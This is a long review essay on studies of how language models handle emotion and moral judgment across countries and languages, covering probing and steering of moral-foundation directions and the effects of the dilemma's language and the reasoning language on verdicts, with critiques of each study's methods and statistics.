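*CULEMO* (Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know what people in six countries would feel in everyday situations. It used 400 questions, such as how you would feel if you didn't tip a waiter. At least five people from each country chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or no particular emotion, and the majority answer counted as correct. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered in English or the country's language, with a sentence saying where they lived.

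For Mexico, seven of the 11 models did better in Spanish, one did equally well, and three did better in English. This is evidence against a general advantage for English when models answer as Latin Americans. It also fits the idea that mixing languages distorted the first comparison in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study, since Belay and colleagues scored Mexican answers only against Mexican ones. Models did do better in English than in some languages with less training text. For example, GPT-4's accuracy for Ethiopia was 54% in English and 29% in Amharic.

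Models also described well-represented groups other than white Americans imperfectly. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and two versions of Claude were all more accurate for Mexico than for the United States, even in English. Accuracy is hard to compare between countries, though, because they differ in how often people reported no emotion. A program that always answered "neutral" would be right about 50% of the time for the United States and 87% for Germany, where the best model scored 72%.

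Most of GPT-4's errors for Germany must therefore have been emotions that Germans didn't report. This looks like the same excess of expression, but the German participants may have understood the "neutral" option differently, since most of them reported no emotion even at being accepted as a medical student.

Some errors looked distinctively American. GPT-4 answered "anger" for all six countries when asked about parents arranging someone's marriage without consulting them. That was the majority answer in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, but people in Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico chose "neutral".

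*Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2025) compares emotion and empathy in Korean and English dialogues and describes a "cultural empathy gap" in language models. A developer's nationality doesn't seem to close such gaps. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), a Chinese model wrote more emotionally than research on human cultures would predict. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that the similarity between two models' ratings didn't depend meaningfully on which countries the models came from.

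## Moral foundations as directions inside a model

Researchers can look for moral concepts in a model's hidden states much as Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion vectors in Claude. Two studies from 2026 did this for the concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, such as care, loyalty and purity. Both found a separate direction for each concern, but not the theory's division between concerns that protect individuals and concerns that hold groups together. Both studies worked only in English, and language models wrote most of the sentences that defined the directions, so the results are weak evidence of whose morality the models learned.

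### From sentences to directions

Researchers who want to find how a model represents loyalty need sentences about loyalty or betrayal, each paired with a neutral sentence that resembles it in every other way. An invented example is "The player sold his team's tactics to its rivals" and "The player explained his team's tactics to its new members". Both mention a player, a team and tactics, so a difference between their hidden states is more likely to come from the betrayal than from the sport.

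A linear probe then learns to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state, so researchers can treat its weights as a direction. A second probe, trained on sentences about care, gives a second direction, and cosine similarity measures how similar the two directions are. If it is close to 1, the model may only represent that something is moral, without distinguishing care from loyalty. If it is 0, the directions are at right angles and have no overlap.

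### Six foundations in OLMo

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) applied this method to three small open models from the Allen Institute for AI that had only been pretrained. Most of the analysis concerns OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers. The six foundations were care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity (another name for purity). The MFQ-2 omits liberty and divides fairness in two. Each foundation had 40 sentence pairs, 32 for training the probe and eight for testing it.

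The probes classified nearly every test sentence correctly. In a middle layer, the average cosine similarity between the foundations' directions was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions are distinct but partly aligned. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes on non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average similarity was 0.013, which corresponds to almost exactly a right angle.

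The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects the measured similarity. When the study compared non-moral concepts with a single set of neutral statements, instead of matching each sentence with its own neutral one, their average similarity rose to 0.53 because each probe had partly learned what distinguishes that neutral set from everything else. The individually matched sentences behind the figure of 0.26 avoid this problem.

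The comparison set has another weakness. Care and loyalty are both moral concerns, while tense and topic belong to no common category. Six sports or six illnesses would probably have something in common too, and would make a fairer comparison. Moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than their neutral partners, and sentiment was the only emotional concept in the comparison set, so it had no other emotional concept to resemble. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common part of the moral directions may be emotional. This is a serious possibility, given how prominent valence is in other models.

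Whatever this common part is, it develops early in pretraining. The average similarity between foundations rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

The study also trained probes on dilemmas, such as one between care and authority in which a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12% of a dilemma's direction came from its two conflicting foundations, compared with 4% from unrelated pairs. The conflicting foundations contributed about equally, so the direction doesn't show which one would prevail, and societies may differ on that.

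### Which foundations are close together

A clustering algorithm put care and sanctity in the same cluster in 10 of the 16 layers, more consistently than any other pair. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. However, the published similarities for two of the layers show no special closeness between them:

| Pair | Layer 7 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | 0.329 | 0.415 |
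| Liberty and authority | 0.324 | 0.393 |
| Fairness and authority | 0.292 | 0.278 |
| Care and fairness | 0.264 | 0.246 |
| Care and sanctity | 0.229 | 0.195 |
| Care and authority | 0.188 | 0.168 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.262 | 0.262 |

Care is closer to fairness than to sanctity in both layers. A clustering algorithm has to assign every item to a cluster, so two concepts that are far from all the others can end up together. Two concepts can also end up together by chance, and if six items are split at random into two clusters of three, any given pair will be together 40% of the time. Being together in 63% of layers is not much more than that, especially since neighbouring layers resemble each other.

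The similarity between liberty and authority is more surprising, because people who value one highly may well distrust the other. But sentences about either are likely to involve someone obeying or resisting power, so the similarity may reflect what the sentences are about more than which values people tend to hold together.

### Why the group test could not reach significance

In this version of the theory, care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. If OLMo had learned this division, foundations in the same set should be more similar than foundations in different sets. In layer 7, the average similarity was 0.265 within sets and 0.260 between them.

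To judge whether such a difference could be due to chance, Reblitz-Richardson compared it with the difference for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are 20 ways to choose the first group, but choosing care, fairness and liberty gives the same division as choosing the other three, so only ten divisions are distinct:

½ × 6! / (3! × 3!) = 10

The p-value is the proportion of these ten divisions that do at least as well as the theory's own. Even if the theory's division had been the best, the p-value would have been 1/10, or 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Therefore, no data could have produced a significant result, as the study notes.

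The actual p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the theory's division never ranked higher than fourth out of ten. This counts against a strong division in these models but can't rule out a weak one. Adding a seventh foundation would help, because seven items can be divided into a group of three and a group of four in 35 ways, which would lower the smallest possible p-value to about 0.03.

Even a decisive test for the division wouldn't show which culture a model's moral concepts came from. Psychologists found the division in questionnaires, where Americans who care more about loyalty also tend to care more about authority. Those answers show which values people hold together, whereas a probe's direction depends on how a model represents sentences. Atari and colleagues also found, using the MFQ-2, that the division is uncommon outside the United States, so a model without it could resemble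 many populations. A better human standard would be ratings from people in several countries of how similar moral violations are to each other, like the ratings Kwon and colleagues collected for emotions.

### Fourteen models and a test on Reddit posts

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied larger models from more developers: seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, each in a base and a post-trained version. They used one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. Instead of training probes, they subtracted one average hidden state from another:

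care direction = average for care scenes − average for scenes that break a social convention

They did the same for fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Using breaches of convention as the contrast should remove what immoral behaviour shares with behaviour that is merely odd.

To compare the directions with human moral perceptions, Yu and colleagues used Reddit posts that people had labelled with the five foundations. They measured how far each post's hidden state pointed along a direction, then checked whether posts labelled "care", for example, scored higher on the care direction than comparison posts did. In the base models this was true of all five foundations, but the differences were modest. A randomly chosen labelled post typically scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post 61% of the time for authority, the clearest foundation, and 56% for loyalty, the weakest, where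 guessing would give 50%. These figures come from the layers where the directions worked best. Yu and colleagues describe the models as aligned with human judgments, which is generous given how weak the tendency is.

The directions were already present in the base models, and post-training changed them differently in each model. Care became easier to detect in Llama-3.1-8B, as did sanctity in Mistral-7B, but all five foundations became harder to detect in Qwen2.5-7B.

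The researchers then steered the models along each direction while the models answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose steadily as they added more of the direction and fell as they subtracted it. The changes to the hidden states were at most 20% of a hidden state's usual size. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, so steering hadn't simply disrupted the models.

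This is evidence that the directions can affect answers. But the researchers chose the layer with the strongest steady effect for each foundation, and the count of 68 covers only the score for the foundation being steered. Steering towards care, for example, might also have raised the score for loyalty.

The effect partly extended beyond the theory's own questionnaire. Steering from authority towards care changed answers to a separate values questionnaire in the predicted direction in 76% of cases, but it moved political self-descriptions as predicted in only four of the 14 models. Chinese Qwen models and French Mistral models were among both the best and worst performers on these tests, so the developer's country doesn't explain the differences.

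### Where the two studies agree and differ

The two studies used different models, sentences and methods, but found similar arrangements, neither of which matches the theory's two groups. Loyalty and authority were the closest pair in both layers of OLMo shown above, and Yu and colleagues found them nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models. In 12 of the 14, fairness was closer to authority than to care, as it was in the published OLMo similarities.

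The main disagreement is about sanctity, which Reblitz-Richardson pairs with care. Yu and colleagues found that sanctity was separate from the other four foundations in 12 of the 14 models, and that care was also fairly isolated. The published OLMo figures fit Yu and colleagues' finding better, because care and sanctity have the lowest average similarity to the other foundations in both layers.

The studies also differ on how important the foundations are to a model. Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as evidence that morality consists of several basic concerns and doesn't reduce to harm. But loyalty and authority nearly merge, which is hard to reconcile with this interpretation. When Reblitz-Richardson had an algorithm sort the moral sentences by their hidden states, without giving it the foundation labels, the clusters bore almost no relation to the foundations, with agreement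 peaking at 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model can therefore contain the distinctions a theory predicts without organising moral text mainly by them.

### Who wrote the sentences and labels

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the OLMo sentence pairs from a few handwritten examples, and automated checks and a language model filtered them. Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to expand a set of English vignettes that psychologists had published in 2015 to about 200 for each foundation. Human experts reviewed the new vignettes. In a separate check, 39 people, mainly doctoral students in computer science and psychology, rated the original and new vignettes as about equally morally wrong (3.45 and 3.31 on a five-point scale).

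Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, describes the Reddit collection as English posts about everyday morality, US politics and French politics, labelled by trained annotators. The annotators applied the five categories of moral foundations theory, so their labels couldn't reveal a moral concern that the theory leaves out.

This makes the method partly circular. The theory supplies the categories, and Claude, which was presumably trained on a great deal of text about the theory, writes sentences to fit them. A probe that separates those sentences shows that OLMo can distinguish loyalty as it appears in Claude's sentences. Other lists of categories might work just as well, such as Curry and colleagues' seven kinds of cooperation or the immoral acts that Beijing students named. If they did, clean directions for care and loyalty would not be evidence that these are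 the basic units of a model's morality.

The instructions for writing the sentences can also affect how close the foundations are to each other. The prompt gpt-5-mini received for scenes of emotional harm, one part of care, ruled out authority roles, group rivalries, family and close friends. Scenes written under these rules will differ from scenes about loyalty and authority regardless of what the model being studied has learned. This may be one reason care was separate from the other foundations. Someone who thinks care is owed first to one's parents would have written different scenes.

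Reblitz-Richardson checked how much the results depended on Claude's sentences by computing new directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 of the human-written vignettes. The directions for different foundations were again partly similar, with average similarities of 0.42 to 0.62 depending on the layer. But this analysis used the same neutral set for all six foundations, which inflates the similarities.

For each foundation, the similarity between the direction from Claude's sentences and the direction from the vignettes ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. The study takes these positive values as evidence that the directions reflect the model and not just one set of sentences, but they are very low. The two care directions had a similarity of 0.19, which is lower than the average similarity between different foundations within the vignettes. This is partly because five vignettes per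 foundation give noisy directions, but the choice of sentences probably matters a great deal too.

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into simpler features, and had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that activated each one. Two of the few sanctity features in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B concerned Christian education for children, which hints at cultural content. But the texts were sampled from English web pages, so ideas of purity from other languages and religions were unlikely to appear.

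The OLMo study had a single category for fairness, and Yu and colleagues averaged the equality and proportionality scores into one. Neither study could therefore have shown whether a model connects the two, as Emiratis do, or separates them, as Belgians do.

### What a test in several languages would need

Translating the English material would be the easiest way to start. Nobody had released a corpus with moral labels in any Slavic language when Skórski had Claude translate about 50,000 labelled posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. Classifiers then identified the foundations almost as well in Polish as in English. Translation therefore preserves most of what the original annotators saw, but the result doesn't show that Polish readers would apply the same labels.

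Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, used machine translation to compare directions for seven concepts, including fairness and truthfulness, in up to 16 languages. In a Llama 2 model trained mostly on English, the English directions were relatively unlike those for other languages. This could mean that the model had learned different concepts in those languages, or just that it had learned the same concepts less well. The researchers set cultural differences aside. They compared each concept only with its own translations, so they didn't measure how the concepts relate to one another within a language.

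*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 "Chinese Social Values", including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. The Chinese model DeepSeek wrote dilemmas in Chinese on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, and two annotators had to approve each dilemma. Directions from the Chinese dilemmas also increased four models' support for these values in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

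So a moral direction can carry over from Chinese to English. But the rejected option in each dilemma put short-term or personal gain first, so a general direction from selfish to decent behaviour might have worked in every language. The study also has a Chinese version of the circularity problem, since the values come from an established list and a model wrote the dilemmas. It doesn't report how close the values are to one another in each language.

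Nobody seems to have run the full experiment yet. People in several countries would write sentences in their own languages about acts they consider immoral, each paired with a neutral sentence. Other speakers of each language would rate how similar the acts are. Researchers could then find a direction for each act in one open model and compare the similarities between these directions in each language with every population's ratings. Six foundations give only 15 pairs to compare, but the 26 acts that Buchtel and colleagues used would give 325.

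The researchers should also translate each country's sentences into the other languages. If the Chinese sentences produced the same structure in English translation, the structure would depend on the acts rather than the language. A more specific test would use *bu daode*, the Chinese term for "immoral". If a model had learned the concept as Beijing students use it, its direction for *bu daode* should be closer to spitting in the street than to killing. The opposite result would fit the finding in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) that changing the language alters models' verdicts more than the moral ideas behind them.

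## The same moral dilemmas in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals*, by Sualeha Farid, Jayden Lin and colleagues, found that language changes a model's verdicts more than its moral ideas. They gave 13 open models the same moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' answers agreed closely with those of native speakers in English, but very little in Hindi. Many of the Hindi scores are lower than a model would get by guessing. English speakers' morals can't explain scores that low, even though the gap between the two languages looks like a sign of them.

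The first version of the study, posted in 2025, tested seven models. The current version includes models from 2026 and covers the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers wrote the prompts in the language they were testing and told the model to reason step by step in that language. The model then had to give its decision as a number, in a fixed format that a program could read.

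### Three sources of human answers

Whether a verdict counts as right depends on whose answers it is compared with, so Farid and colleagues used three sources. The first consists of MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 scenarios about breaking a rule, and the much larger ETHICS collection. English speakers supplied the answers for both.

The second source is *CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese set of 30,388 multiple-choice questions based on a television programme about morality and on newspaper and academic accounts of moral failings. ChatGPT helped draft the scenes and options, and 15 students annotated them. An action counts as wrong if it violates one of five principles: goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation. Some resulting judgments are unusual. In one question, a grandmother who used to be a chef violates goodness if she doesn't teach the children to cook.

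The third source was UniMoral, a dataset of answers from native speakers of all six languages. Kumar and Jurgens, who also co-wrote the Farid study, collected it through the survey platform Prolific for *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025). Participants read a dilemma and chose between two actions. The comparison with models used 194 dilemmas and counted the majority choice of three people in each language as the right answer.

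Farid and colleagues describe UniMoral as free of translation, but only the answers were originally written in each language. A Llama model wrote most of the dilemmas in English and reworded the rest from Reddit posts, and translation software then produced the versions in the other five languages. In one dilemma, a police officer can either arrest his cousin on weak evidence or hold off and investigate further. In the Chinese version that Kumar and Jurgens print, the second option leaves out the action and mentions only its risks. Chinese speakers who chose the arrest may have done so because it was the only option that made sense.

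Three people are also too few to represent a language's speakers. If 60% of Hindi speakers prefer one action, the majority of three randomly chosen speakers will prefer it only about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). A model that always predicted the action most Hindi speakers prefer would therefore be marked wrong on about a third of such dilemmas. Languages whose speakers agree more will have higher scores, even if the model predicts the majority preference equally well in every language.

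### Scores by language

The study measures agreement with an F1 score. Suppose that people chose the first action in 50 of 100 dilemmas, and that a model chooses it in 40, of which 30 are among those 50. Its precision is 30/40, or 0.75, and its recall is 30/50, or 0.60. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

The same calculation for the second action gives 0.73. The weighted F1 score is the average of the two, weighted by how often people chose each action, and here it is 0.70. When people's choices are evenly split, as they nearly are in UniMoral, random guessing scores about 0.5 and always choosing the same action scores 0.33.

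These are the averages of the published scores for the 13 models:

| Language of the question | English speakers' answers (MoralExceptQA) | Chinese answers (CMoralEval) | Native speakers' answers (UniMoral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

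On the Chinese questions, Farid and colleagues report the highest score for Russian, though English ties with it on the plain average. Either way, asking in Chinese did not help the models match Chinese answers.

That column is weak evidence about Chinese morality, because nearly all the scores are at or below chance. The questions are easy, such as whether a jogger should rescue a drowning child. The models weren't guessing, since guesses in English and Chinese would disagree half the time, and their answers disagreed only 18% of the time.

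The problem may be in the answer key. Half of the questions in CMoralEval ask for the least appropriate action, so their "correct" answer is the immoral one. The researchers converted every question into a yes-or-no judgment of a single action, but they don't mention reversing these answers when they describe the conversion. If they didn't reverse them, a model with perfect judgment would score about 0.5.

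### Foreign morals or weak language skills

A low score in Hindi has two obvious explanations. Models might apply moral norms learned from English to other languages, or their moral judgments might be more or less random in languages that made up little of their training data. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, an early study, described both possibilities in 2022.

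The first column of the table helps decide between them. If models applied English morals when answering in Hindi, their answers should match those of English speakers. But their Hindi answers match English speakers' answers to MoralExceptQA no better than they match Hindi speakers' answers to UniMoral, averaging 0.32 in both cases. Arabic answers also score low against English speakers' answers, so the models aren't reproducing English speakers' judgments in either language.

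Random beliefs don't fully explain the scores either, because random answers to UniMoral would score about 0.5. Eleven of the 13 models scored 0.35 or less in Hindi, and two of those scored 0.13. A model can score that low by choosing the same option nearly every time, or by giving answers the scoring program can't read, if these count as wrong. In the first version of the study, only answers in the requested format were scored, and models often broke the format in Hindi and Urdu. The current version has no explanation of how unreadable answers were scored.

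Results for single models also suggest a problem with the prompts or the scoring. In Hindi, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 on the ETHICS questions about justice and 0.13 on those about duty. The model knew the same amount of Hindi each time, and English speakers supplied both sets of answers. But each set had its own prompt in each language, 48 prompts in all, and a badly worded prompt could lower a score sharply. Among the Gemma models, the smallest scored 0.67 on the native Arabic answers and the largest scored 0.13, although the largest is unlikely to know less Arabic. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had the best Hindi score (0.79) but scored only 0.47 in Spanish.

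Weak language skills probably matter too. One question in the study concerns somebody who usually exercises with a trainer but has stopped because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. Asked in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, a model called this reasonable. In Hindi, it gave no readable answer. In Arabic, it called the decision unreasonable because the trainer could no longer train effectively and continuing with her would be pointless. That explanation supports stopping, so it contradicts the verdict. This looks like a mistake in reading or logic rather than a different view of what people owe their trainers.

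*MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of skill. It pairs each dilemma with a description of a character whose values determine the right answer. A model only has to work out what this person would think, so it needs no moral views of its own. A directly translated dilemma might still give Korean readers a story about Thanksgiving, so the researchers adapted the dilemmas to each culture and had native speakers check them. Three small models still scored 11 to 16 points lower (out of 100) in Korean, Hindi and Malay than in English, Chinese and Spanish.

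Lee and colleagues then trained each model on its own explanations that had led to correct answers. This training, combined with a prompt that made the model choose relevant moral theories first, raised Qwen3-8B's Malay score by 13 points. So a model can score badly in a language even when it is told whose values to use, and training in reasoning can recover some of the lost points. The low Hindi and Arabic scores in the Farid study are therefore poor evidence that the models were using another culture's values.

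The finding that verdicts depend on language holds up better, because it doesn't require an answer key and also appears in languages the models handle well. The models gave different verdicts in English and Chinese on 21% of the questions from English sources. On UniMoral, verdicts in any two of English, Spanish and Russian differed on only 9% to 13% of the questions. Some of these differences may be ordinary inconsistency, since a model can also give different verdicts when it gets the same question twice in one language. The design also can't separate the effect of reading a dilemma in Chinese from the effect of reasoning in Chinese. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) separates these effects by varying the two languages independently.

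### How the models explained their verdicts

Farid and colleagues compared reasoning across languages using the explanations generated by Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the highest average score. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated how strongly each of ten ethical frameworks had influenced each explanation. The frameworks include utilitarianism, which judges actions by their outcomes, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. An expert checked 40 of the labelled explanations, a small sample for six languages.

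The model reasoned mainly about outcomes in every language except Hindi, where duty was more prominent. In all six languages, it usually identified the problem and applied an ethical principle, and it almost never suggested asking anyone for advice.

People's accounts of their choices varied more. Kumar and Jurgens asked participants to rate how well their chosen action reflected rules, the good of the majority, people's rights and good character. Every group rated character highly, but Spanish speakers also emphasised the good of the majority, Russian speakers leaned towards rules, and Arabic and Hindi speakers rated rights highly. The model's focus on outcomes therefore fits Spanish speakers better than Russian speakers, although a person's rating of a choice and a model's rating of a text are only loosely comparable.

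Weak language skills wouldn't explain why a model reasons alike in five languages, but the prompts could, because they told the model what kind of reasoning to use. The Hindi prompt for one set, for example, begins by telling the model that it is an expert in utilitarian ethics. Giving equivalent instructions in six languages is likely to produce similar explanations. MoralExceptQA and UniMoral don't belong to any one ethical theory, so results for those two sets alone would be more informative.

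The first version of the study found that reasoning in Hindi and Urdu emphasised duty and divine command, while reasoning in English and Spanish emphasised outcomes and social agreements. It connected this contrast with cultural differences in the World Values Survey. The contrast mostly disappeared in the revision, but it is hard to tell why because the revision changed the models and some of the languages. The contrast may have been specific to the older models. The reasoning is also an explanation that a model writes for a reader, and it needn't reflect the moral directions in the model's hidden states.

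### Values and verdicts

Farid and colleagues also asked whether each community's values predict the models' choices. Everyone who answered UniMoral had completed the MFQ-2, so each dilemma came with the moral profiles of the people who judged it. The researchers used a regression to test whether models tended to choose a particular action when those people scored high on care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity.

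Few moral values predicted the models' choices. Care didn't in any language. Fairness did in English and Spanish, but in opposite directions. Authority and purity both did in Russian, and no value did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. The study concludes that the models' decisions rarely reflect the values of the communities whose languages they use.

That may be true, but this test is unlikely to show it. The MFQ-2 measures a person's general values, and which three people judged a given dilemma was largely chance. The model wasn't given their profiles. Suppose three devout Hindi speakers happened to judge Kevin's dilemma, and three who weren't devout judged another about a school. A model that perfectly represented Hindi speakers as a whole would not answer the two dilemmas differently because of who had judged them. Its choices would be unrelated to the profiles, just like those of a model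 that had learned nothing about Hindi speakers.

A better test would start with the human choices. If Hindi speakers who value loyalty choose to protect the cousin more often than those who don't, researchers could describe one speaker of each kind to the model and check whether its predictions differ in the same way. Kumar and Jurgens tried something similar when they gave three small models each participant's MFQ-2 scores and asked them to predict that person's choices. On average, the models did no better than chance.

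### Tracing answers to training text

If a model's moral reasoning in Arabic came from English sources, its training data might show it. Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute publishes the data for OLMo-2-32B. It also provides a tool, OLMoTrace, that searches the training text for word-for-word matches with stretches of a model's output. Farid and colleagues traced 26,382 English answers and about 7,000 in the other five languages.

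Only about 3% of the words (strictly, tokens) in the English answers were part of a match. In UniMoral, the figure ranged from 1.8% for Hindi to 3.9% for Russian. In the English answers, 86% of the matching text was in the model's step-by-step reasoning and only about 1% was in the decision itself. Right and wrong answers contained equal amounts of matching text. So there is little sign that OLMo recites memorised moral verdicts. However, the researchers capped the density of matches at 5%, which may have limited how much copying they could find.

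The sources varied with the language of the answer. One large web crawl supplied more than 90% of the matching documents for English, about half for Chinese and 18% for Russian. Documents with a web address were usually in the same language as the answer (97% of the time for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish).

This is weaker evidence of where the moral ideas came from than it seems, because a tool that looks for identical wording will mostly match Chinese answers to Chinese documents, even if the model learned the idea from English. The matches also have little to do with morality. The ten pages that most often matched Chinese answers include an article about a restaurant's design and two about video games. The Russian list includes a page on financial trading and three from the how-to site wikiHow.

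For answers in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, the same lists contain more pages in English than in the language of the answer. Many of these English pages are about the relevant region, such as blogs on Palestinian politics for Arabic and an Indian court judgment for Hindi. A page's language is therefore an unreliable guide to the culture it describes. To find out where a moral idea came from, researchers would have to remove a set of documents, retrain the model and see whether its verdicts change.

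### The morals of stories

Multiple-choice questions limit how much cultural difference a model's answers can show, and formatting errors can hide the differences that exist. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) avoided both problems by asking people and models to state the moral of a story in their own words. Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, and used translation software to produce every summary in all 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same task, answering as a native speaker from the relevant country.

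The researchers compared pairs of morals by cosine similarity. By this measure, the morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to individual people's morals than people's morals were to each other. That can happen when a model gives a typical answer. If one reader says a story is about courage, another says it is about truth, and a third says it is about courage in seeking the truth, the third moral resembles each of the other two more than they resemble each other.

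Both models also varied much less across languages than people did. GPT-4o's moral for one story included the word for "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. The morals people wrote were more idiosyncratic. A reader of the Korean story wrote that fate takes strange paths, while the models wrote about love and sacrifice.

Most of the variety missing from the models' answers is variety between individuals, although Wu and Piper describe the result as cultural flattening. People who wrote morals for the same story differed nearly as much when they shared a language as when they didn't. The average similarity between their morals was 0.42 across languages and only 0.011 higher within a language, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A single model answering in 14 languages will therefore be more uniform than 14 people, even if it gets every cultural difference right. A fairer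 test would check whether the model's answers show the same small differences between languages, in the same direction, as people's do.

The values differed too. When GPT-4o and Gemini sorted the morals into ten basic human values, the models' morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than the human morals did, and rarer ones such as power and hedonism less often. According to GPT-4o's labels, 36% of the human morals expressed none of the ten, compared with 3% of the models'. Researchers have found that cultures mostly agree on the common values and differ more on the rare ones, so a model that underuses the rare ones will miss much of what distinguishes one culture from another.

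In more than 2,100 choices between two morals, people from all the language groups preferred GPT-4o's to those written by other people, including people from their own country. When both morals were written by people, they slightly preferred the one from their own culture. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore have little reason to correct the uniformity of its model's morals, and might well increase it.

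These results also help interpret the Hindi and Arabic scores. The strongest models in the story study gave more similar responses across languages, while the weaker models in the dilemma study gave more varied ones. Two small models in the story study also varied across languages more than people did, but their morals were further from human ones, so Wu and Piper attribute the variation to poor answers rather than cultural sensitivity. Variation between languages indicates cultural knowledge only if it matches the differences between people. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with survey data from many countries and found that one model's moral judgments changed with the language but did not preserve the differences between nations.

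## The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

A man's girlfriend of six months, a recovering addict, is pregnant. His wealthy parents refuse to support her financially unless she takes a paternity test. A language model condemned the parents when given this story in English, but the same model sided with them when given a Chinese translation.

The change could come from reading the story in Chinese or from reasoning about it in Chinese. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Nan Li, Bo Kang and Tijl De Bie (2026) tested the two separately. For the paternity test, the verdict changed with the language of the reasoning. Across nine models, changing the reasoning language affected the rate of blame about twice as much as changing the story's language did. But reasoning in Chinese mostly made the models more lenient, which moved their answers further from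 the Chinese ones they were supposed to match.

### Four combinations of languages

An ordinary test compares an English story and English reasoning with a Chinese story and Chinese reasoning. Both languages change together, so the test can't show which one mattered. Li and colleagues added the two mixed conditions, an English story with Chinese reasoning and a Chinese story with English reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model blames the narrator in these percentages of stories:

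| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 45 | 37 |
| Story in Chinese | 42 | 35 |

An ordinary test would find only the drop from 45% to 35%. With all four numbers, each effect is the average size of the change when one language switches and the other stays the same:

reasoning effect = (|37 − 45| + |35 − 42|) / 2 = 7.5 points

input effect = (|42 − 45| + |35 − 37|) / 2 = 2.5 points

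The formula ignores direction, so a model that becomes harsher counts as much as one that becomes more lenient.

The researchers used 847 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge whether they acted wrongly. They took another 1,048 from the Chinese benchmark CMoralEval and rewrote them as first-person stories in the same style. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine of the 13 models in the study completed all four conditions, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Grok 4 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5.

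For the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the rate of blame by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the input language shifted it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were 6.9 and 3.3. The effects varied widely between models. Changing the reasoning language shifted Ernie's rate by over 20 points, while each change shifted Claude's by less than 3.

The study's detailed table of Reddit blame rates gives larger averages, about 11.3 and 7.2 points, but that table probably contains errors. It shows Grok's blame rate changing by about 19 points with the reasoning language, although only 12% of Grok's verdicts changed. A rate can't change by more than the share of verdicts that change.

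Some models also did not always follow the instruction to reason in English about Chinese stories. Among the six that followed it more than 90% of the time, the effects were 5.2 and 3.5 points, a ratio closer to 1.5 than to 2.

### Leaning one way or changing back and forth

Changing the language of the dilemma reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the language of the reasoning. On the Reddit dilemmas, each change reversed about 18% of verdicts. On the Chinese ones, changing the language of the dilemma reversed 16%, and changing the language of the reasoning reversed 13%. But the reversals caused by the dilemma's language partly cancelled out. If ten verdicts change from "wrong" to "not wrong" and ten others change the opposite way, the rate of blame stays the same. When the reasoning switched from English to Chinese, 68% of the reversals were from blame to no blame. The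 main result is therefore about leniency, and the language of the dilemma still affects individual verdicts.

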